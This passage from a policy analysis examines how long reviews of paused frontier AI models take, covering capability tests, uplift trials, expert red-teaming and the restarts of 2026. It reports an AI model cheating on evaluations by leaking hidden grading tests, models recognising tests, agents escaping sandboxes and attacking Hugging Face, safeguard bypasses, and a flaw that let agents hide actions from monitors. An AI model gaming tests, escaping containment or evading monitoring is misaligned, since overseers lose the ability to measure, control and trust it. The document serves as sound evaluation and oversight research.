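The calculation holds only for the methods the testers tried. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that the set-up gives the model a fair chance. METR found seven problem tasks in its suite when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a task is impossible because a tool is missing, the model will fail it 60 times out of 60, and the 5% bound won't show what the model could do with that tool. Weak scaffolding causes the same problem. Repeating GPT-4 Turbo's early cyber test thousands of times would have given a very precise estimate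 of its score with the early scaffolding, but better scaffolding later multiplied that score.

Reviewers with a few days left shouldn't automatically use them to repeat the same tests. A new scaffold or a larger budget may reveal more, although there is no formula for how much confidence a second or third method adds.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated, a problem that neither repeating the tests nor a bigger budget would have solved. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task had ruled out. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

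The result depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts in question as successes rather than failures changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

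None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR had no data left for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of round-the-clock work.

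Extra time would help here only if testers used it to fix the tests. Running the same suite for another month would produce more disputed cases of cheating. The confidence interval under each scoring rule might shrink, but the three estimates would stay far apart. METR would have to close the loopholes and then run the tests again. It might also have to change its instructions, since it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

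METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Reviewers of a paused model could use the same kinds of evidence and meet their deadline, but they would have to rely on the developer's figures and assume that the model hadn't broken the trend. That assumption would be in dispute if the pause was prompted by concern about a sudden jump in ability.

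For some alarms, the cheating would be evidence. A model that breaks into its own grading system has demonstrated a cyber skill, whatever its time horizon. Reviewers investigating a cyber alarm might learn more from studying those attempts than from deciding how to score them.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can delay a review in much the same way, because testers may have to design new experiments before more testing is worthwhile. Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on the 26th, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but didn't think the model's good behaviour meant much because the model so often wrote that it was probably being tested.

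Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. The statement it wrote with Anthropic says its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo had at most 12 days before the launch, but extra days with its existing tests would not have helped. Apollo doesn't say how long the new experiments would have taken.

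UK AISI's tests of the same model suggest that the problem is also hard to detect. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier Claude models in the study. But it was better than those models at telling tests from real use when the testers asked it directly. Shown two conversations, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Shown a single test, it identified it as one 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% or less for the older models.

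Apollo saw a lot of this commentary and UK AISI saw very little, but they used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints, so both observations could be accurate. Anthropic's investigation also found that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. A drop in such remarks is therefore not evidence that the model mistook the test for a real situation.

If a pause is ordered because a model seemed to deceive its developer, the model's ability to recognise tests could be the main cause of delay. Testers might have to build scenarios that look more like real use, check whether the model can still tell they are tests, and only then test its behaviour. Anthropic has tried suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested to see whether it behaves worse. That requires access to the model's internals, so outside reviewers would need the developer's help or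 the model's weights.

For a pause over cyber or biology skills, the effect is usually smaller. A success counts whether or not the model knew it was being tested, so only its failures are in doubt. METR looked for signs of deliberate failure in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's visible reasoning and found none, but described its evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had deliberately suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had not pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Reviewers could get such assurances in a day, but checking them independently would take much longer.

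Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment, but thinks the danger was small in this case. Reviewers couldn't sensibly rely on a model for this work if they suspected it of deception. They would have to use a different model or do the work by hand, and either could be slower.

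### The cost of building new tests

Sometimes the existing tests are too easy. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Another month of runs can't raise a score of 100%, so reviewers need harder tasks to measure how far a model is above the threshold.

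Hard test tasks are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

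A set of 20 would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. That is a lot for a small testing company, but less than half the assumed $4.8 million cost of one idle day of training. If a developer or a government paid, money needn't be the obstacle in a pause review. Finding sellers, agreeing a price and checking that each flaw is real would still take time, and a flaw stops being secret once somebody else publishes it. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench avoided buying flaws by using recently published ones. This is cheaper, but only works while the flaws are too new for the model to have seen in training.

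One frontier developer told Canal not to worry because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. The break-ins of July 2026 make that test method hard to recommend.

Tests of AI research skill depend more on experts' time than on purchases. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk about METR's work, describes tasks with an unusual twist, so that a model can't just repeat a memorised solution. In one, the model must build a language model without using division or exponentiation. To measure how people perform on these tasks, METR collected about 44 expert days of attempts. That would take one expert nearly nine working weeks, while ten could finish in a week if they were all free at once. Somebody also has to write the tasks and the grading software before the experts can begin.

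Organisations could do most of this before an alarm, but they have other work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that because METR has limited capacity, it may measure a public model late or not at all. A review body that wanted fresh tests ready at all times would have to pay people to keep replacing them, even in years when nobody ordered a pause.

A new test suite also makes old results harder to use. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves hadn't changed. If reviewers replace their tests in the middle of a review, they have to rerun older models before they can compare the flagged model's new score with theirs. Rerunning three older models raises the 3,000 run-hours in the earlier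 example to 12,000, which takes 25 days with 20 attempts running at once or five days with 100.

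## How long human studies and expert red-teaming take

An automated test measures what a model does on its own. If reviewers fear that a model could help an amateur make a virus, they also need to know what people can do with it. The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, which takes far longer than an automated test. In the largest laboratory trial published by early 2026, participants worked for eight weeks, and the results came out almost six months after they finished.

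Reviewers can get evidence from people sooner by running the exercise outside the laboratory or by asking experts to probe the model directly. Both methods save time because they address a somewhat different question from a laboratory study.

### The stages of an uplift study

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on that trial. The researchers recruited 153 novices around Boston and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Every participant attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One of the trial's authors describes its staffing and cost in an article for METR (2026). The durations below come from these two accounts.

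| Stage | What it involves | Documented duration |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Choosing and piloting safe tasks, registering the plan in advance | Only a total for the whole trial: four people for over a year |
| Ethics approval | An outside board reviews the risks to participants | – |
| Recruitment | Advertising and screening | – |
| Training | Laboratory safety, and practice with AI models | Four hours for the AI training |
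| Task | Unsupervised laboratory work | Eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours |
| Scoring | Staff check samples without knowing who had AI | Up to 24 hours for each DNA sequencing result |
| Analysis and publication | Statistics, writing, security review | 180 days from the last session to the paper |

The laboratory work took less than a sixth of the time the team spent on the trial. METR's author thinks future teams could move faster because this team has learned how to run such a study. A review body that already had a protocol, a laboratory and standing ethics approval could skip much of the preparation.

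The task itself is harder to shorten. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about 20 full working days, but participants had to wait for cells to grow, which extra staff can't speed up. A shorter trial might also have made the AI look more helpful than it did after eight weeks, because people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

The 180 days after the last session probably overstate the delay for a pause review, because reviewers could read the results before publication. That period includes a check by an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which had to authorise publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, announcing a study of the same design, left the timing of the release to such a board. Hong and colleagues don't say how much of the 180 days went into analysis.

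### What eight weeks of laboratory work showed

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

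Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less successful, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average before giving up or running out of time, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

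The best argument for waiting for such a trial is that these results surprised people. OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use, had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. According to METR, several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results. A developer whose model was on hold because of a high benchmark score would have good reason to want this evidence.

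But by the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, developers had released newer models than those used in the trial. The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Participants also got GPT-5 for the last 16 days and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The newer models included Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

A paused model would at least stay the same throughout a trial, a guarantee that ordinary researchers often lack. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the team could no longer access the earlier version. An update during a three-month study can leave participants using different models without the researchers knowing.

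The trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help a more skilled user. Participants had four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used such a model would probably gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

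### How many people a trial needs

Even a long trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without the model and reviewers want to detect a rise to 10%. They use the usual 5% significance level (two-sided) and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

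Here *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.10 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The two square roots are 0.3725 and 0.3708, so *n* is 1.0423² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people in each group.

That makes 870 people, nearly six times as many as in the Boston trial. A laboratory that could take 153 people at a time would need six eight-week rounds, or 48 weeks. Six such laboratories could finish in eight weeks if each had the staff. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000.

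Hong and colleagues expected to need about 75 people per group, because their pilots suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes 141 people in each group, and a rise from 5% to 25% takes 49. A trial with 100 people could therefore give good grounds for confirming a pause if the model made novices five times as successful. But if the trial found no difference, the model might still have doubled their chances of success.

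*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that people vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where the AI helps and where it misleads. An earlier version of ChatGPT, for example, kept telling people to press red buttons that didn't exist. The paper describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein, a task that took about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

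Such observations would help a developer decide what to fix, but they're harder to use for a verdict, because two extra successes among five people could be luck. Romero-Severson and colleagues also warn that studies like their pilot can take months to plan and run.

### Faster substitutes

The quickest large studies ask people to write plans instead of carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Amazon invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 took part. One group planned an attack with only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.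 Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Amazon decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the model gave no material uplift in biology.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 novices worked on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four test sets where a comparison was possible.

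Different tasks and models could explain much of the disagreement. Amazon also required its biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course, while Zhang and colleagues chose people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. A reviewer who ran only one of these studies could easily reach a conclusion that the other would contradict.

| Method | Participants | Time on the task | What it can't show |
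|---|---|---|---|
| Written attack plans (Gupta and colleagues) | 527 novices | One or two days | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Whether a right answer leads to a working experiment |
| Small laboratory pilot (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 10 novices | About three days | Whether the difference is more than luck |
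| Automated tests (AI Security Institute) | None | A few days | How people would use the model's answers |

These times exclude preparation. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants worked through their questions over two months. The other 47 typically did one long task each, which could produce results within days if everyone worked at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same models as Hong and colleagues, so the gap between their results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. Both groups in the Boston laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos, unlike written answers, show how to handle cells. Computer-based studies therefore seem likely to exaggerate how much AI would help a novice in practice. If such a study found no gain for novices, reviewers would have some reason to lift the pause, but the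 2025 models already produced a large gain, and newer ones are unlikely to do worse.

Anthropic uses several of these methods together. The table of contents of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists separate sections on expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated biology tests. In the virology trial, people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Comparing two models this way helps reviewers if they already know how dangerous the older one is, though a protocol with fewer errors may still fail in a laboratory.

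Some of these trials have been very small. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. If five people had the model and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Small trials can still give cause for concern, though. Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

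Automated tests are the fastest, but testers still need human studies to interpret the results. The AI Security Institute uses human studies to work out what level of ability should cause concern, then uses cheaper automated tests to track whether models reach it. This only works while the tests can still distinguish between models. On long virology tasks, the models in the Mythos Preview card scored between 0.79 and 1.00, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

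### Red-teaming by experts

Expert red-teaming fits more easily into a short review, because it needs no control group and the experts can start as soon as they have the model. The AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for its middle tier of testing, which includes some expert red-teaming. It allowed "several weeks" for the top tier, which includes full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study. An uplift study on the scale of the Boston trial wouldn't fit in that time. The Institute published these figures before 2025 and called the tiers a work in progress.

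The effort varies widely. Two experts with experience in chemical weapons defence red-teamed Mythos Preview for chemical risks, according to *Section 2*. Microsoft's team of more than 70 spent several weeks on multiple checkpoints of GPT-5, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. How many of them worked full time isn't public, but 70 people working full time for three weeks would put in 1,050 working days, which would take a team of five about ten months.

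Developers depend heavily on human studies and expert red-teaming to assess the most serious biological dangers. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's system card. In a review on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR concludes that most of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold rests on its failures in red-teaming, where it fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the threshold newer than one from May.

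A reviewer who wanted to check an expert judgement about whether an idea for a new weapon is any good would need equally qualified experts. More computing power can improve elicitation in an automated test, but it can't settle that question.

### Safeguards and capability

Red-teamers often test a model's safeguards, which is separate from testing what the model can do. Over several generations of models, the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The six hours it needed for GPT-5.5 fit the upward trend.

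The longer search time suggests that safeguards have improved, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model could do once someone gets past them. It also means that reviewers learn very little from an hour of failed attempts.

Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their trial mainly tested capability. Zhang and colleagues' participants faced safeguards, but 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Amazon tested both. After finding the radiological uplift, it trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

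That retest supports releasing the model with its protections in place. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without the content filter, so reviewers worried about theft would need a separate test of the unfiltered model. Testing both versions on people would take more participants or more time.

### Waiting for specialists and approvals

The experts who grade the results are often the hardest people to find for these studies. Amazon needed people with advanced research training, weapons expertise or decades of work around nuclear reactors. It found 12 technical experts for chemistry, 12 for biology and 11 each for radiological and nuclear plans, though the last two groups were largely the same people. Altogether, 67 experts graded about 700 plans. Each plan needed at least four grades, so the average expert gave about 42. If each grade took an hour, that would be more than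 a full working week for people who usually have other jobs.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could grade the plans first and experts could then check the grades. That would save time, but somebody would have to show that the models' grades matched those of experts before a pause depended on them.

METR's author considers finding staff, especially people who can run the operations, a bigger obstacle than money. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million. Studies of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be harder still, because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define.

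Researchers in a hurry often recruit whoever is available. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A developer could save weeks by testing its own employees, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that employees may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people who might misuse a model.

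Approvals can delay both the start of a study and the release of its results. The Boston and Los Alamos teams both needed approval from an ethics board, but neither says how long that took. Some reviewers may also need security clearance because, according to the AI Security Institute, working out how an attack might happen often requires highly sensitive information. There seems to be no published figure for how long clearances delay this kind of testing. A standing panel of cleared experts would avoid that delay if its members were available when an alarm was raised.

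A METR author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from model launches, and using them to check what results on faster benchmarks mean. The author would accept the gaps between trials only if developers could still tighten a released model's safeguards and the risk in the meantime was tolerable. A model poses less risk while it is paused, but its developer could wait months for the next trial to start.

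The author also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining as new models appear. Since participants would already be joining, a flagged model could be added almost at once. At the pace of the Boston trial, reviewers would still wait eight weeks for the laboratory work, and longer if too few new participants were joining to fill both groups.

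## How long it took to end the halts of 2026

A trial on the scale of the Boston study would keep a model on hold for months, and several rounds of elicitation can take weeks. The third point of dispute is whether reviewers must do all this before ending a halt. The companies and the one government that ended halts in 2026 acted as if this work wasn't required. Their halts lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, and none ended with a full capability assessment by an independent body.

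| Halt | What stopped | Length | Who ended it | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All customer access | 18 days | US government | What convinced the government |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; perhaps six for the largest run | OpenAI | Some smaller runs still on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI | Whether the repairs would hold |
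| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | At most 39 days | Anthropic | Why the models had misbehaved |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic | Some environments not yet reviewed |

OpenAI hasn't said when it paused its largest run. The six-week estimate is right only if the pause began soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in mid-July.

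### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June is the closest case to an official pause review, because a government both imposed it and lifted it. It wasn't a training halt, as Anthropic had already released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cyber work.

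On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

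Anthropic, the government and partners including Amazon then spent about two weeks reviewing the report. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work.

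This comparison is quick and gives a clear answer, but it tests only the bypass and doesn't show that the model is safe. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, which another bypass might have exposed. The case for restoring access therefore also depended on how well the safeguards worked.

The safeguards include safety classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure doesn't expose anything serious. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within this safety margin. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

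Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who kept retrying might still get through, but Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which some users complained about within days of the model's return.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results, so outsiders can't tell what it tried or how long it spent. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that CAISI repeated a full assessment of the model's cyber skills during the suspension.

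There is little evidence from the government's side. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 26 June. According to the article, Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. His account is of a negotiation and doesn't show whether the comparison with weaker models, the new classifier or Anthropic's promises about future testing mattered most, so the 18 days can't be divided into testing time and bargaining time.

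The government lifted the suspension in stages. On 26 June, after 14 days, it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, even though that model had fewer safeguards, so it evidently considered who the users were as well as what the model could do. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Some other Mythos 5 partners were still waiting for access.

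The 18 days included only 11 business days, about half of the European code's minimum for testing. It might have taken less time if the two sides had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to warrant action. Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and it is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary 30-day examinations, didn't set a public standard either.

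### Three restarts at OpenAI

OpenAI's first restart of the summer was its fastest, and it went badly. Agents in its research systems had found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and by 4 July their activity had caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. OpenAI says its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, after which cyber evaluations resumed.

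A new set of cyber tests was under way by 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had a new message board by the next evening, and that hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. The earlier repair had closed a known hole, but the agents still had a reason to look for other ways to cheat, because many of the test tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

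OpenAI's second restart took longer. After the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly soon, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, staff strengthened the barriers around training, tested them for weak points by attacking them, and extended automated monitoring to more of the company's work.

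This halt was partial, and OpenAI acknowledges that some research continued under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cyber research were still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and meanwhile trained smaller models to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. Starting with small runs is sensible, though it assumes that problems in a large run will also show up in a small one. On 28 August, with new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.

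Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had therefore restarted its largest run without clearing Astra, while its assessment of the model was heading towards a finding of danger. OpenAI considered it enough to have changed the conditions under which Astra's successors would train.

One of the tests reported on 1 September checked for a repeat of the July behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the attack began and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it ran the test on Astra, so we can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would misbehave. The test was also OpenAI's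 own and covered only one kind of temptation.

The new arrangements depend heavily on monitoring, including automated reading of the model's visible reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this text doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to limit it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored, and a developer that ends a halt this way keeps paying that cost after work resumes.

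On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models again. A failure so soon after the restart is evidence that the August repairs were inadequate, because one of their main aims was to isolate models from the internet. OpenAI would presumably reply that it caught the problem early this time, which was the purpose of the monitoring.

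The third restart came on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported that agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

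OpenAI added that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes. The agents had searched for days at most, and any fix can introduce a new mistake, so a second search after the repairs would be more reassuring than the first. OpenAI's statement, as The Tribune quotes it, doesn't mention a second search.

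One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI contacted them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer can often patch its own copy of such software at once, but a reviewer who wanted to see the official fix would have to wait for volunteers or another company to publish it.

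OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so anyone who thought 11 days was too short had no chance to object before training resumed. A wider review of what OpenAI's agents had done since July was still going on, and the company had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

### What outsiders checked

The outside investigation of the July attack didn't determine whether OpenAI could resume work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed its terms with the company on 29 July. They published their report on 26 August, 28 days later and two days before the largest run restarted. They spent only six of those days on OpenAI's premises.

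They had to answer seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement excluded four things that somebody deciding whether to end a halt would want to know: how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, what repairs it planned, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

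Even the limited questions took longer to answer than the two days on site originally planned. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the early data had gaps, and each visit led them to revise and expand the report substantially. They worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity on the first two visits and had about 1,300 by the end.

The investigators used AI agents to read most of this material, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and Wijk and colleagues expect that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators couldn't question the other model, which had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators still think they couldn't have done such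 an investigation in the time available without AI help.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and refuse access next time. The investigators were still able to state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR has itself called for deeper investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to conduct or at least review these investigations, which should establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it.

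A separate pilot came closer to testing the safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI, in an early trial of the embedded assessments that OpenAI later agreed with four organisations. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

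These flaws matter because OpenAI relied on monitoring to justify the restarts. But the researchers examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so the flaws may have been gone by the time the large run restarted. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified those fixes when they published a summary on 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended.

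The pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a much shorter public version. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the public version, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it removed. Two people with good access needed three weeks to find serious flaws in one monitoring system, and more than two months later no outsider had confirmed the repairs.

### Anthropic's halts

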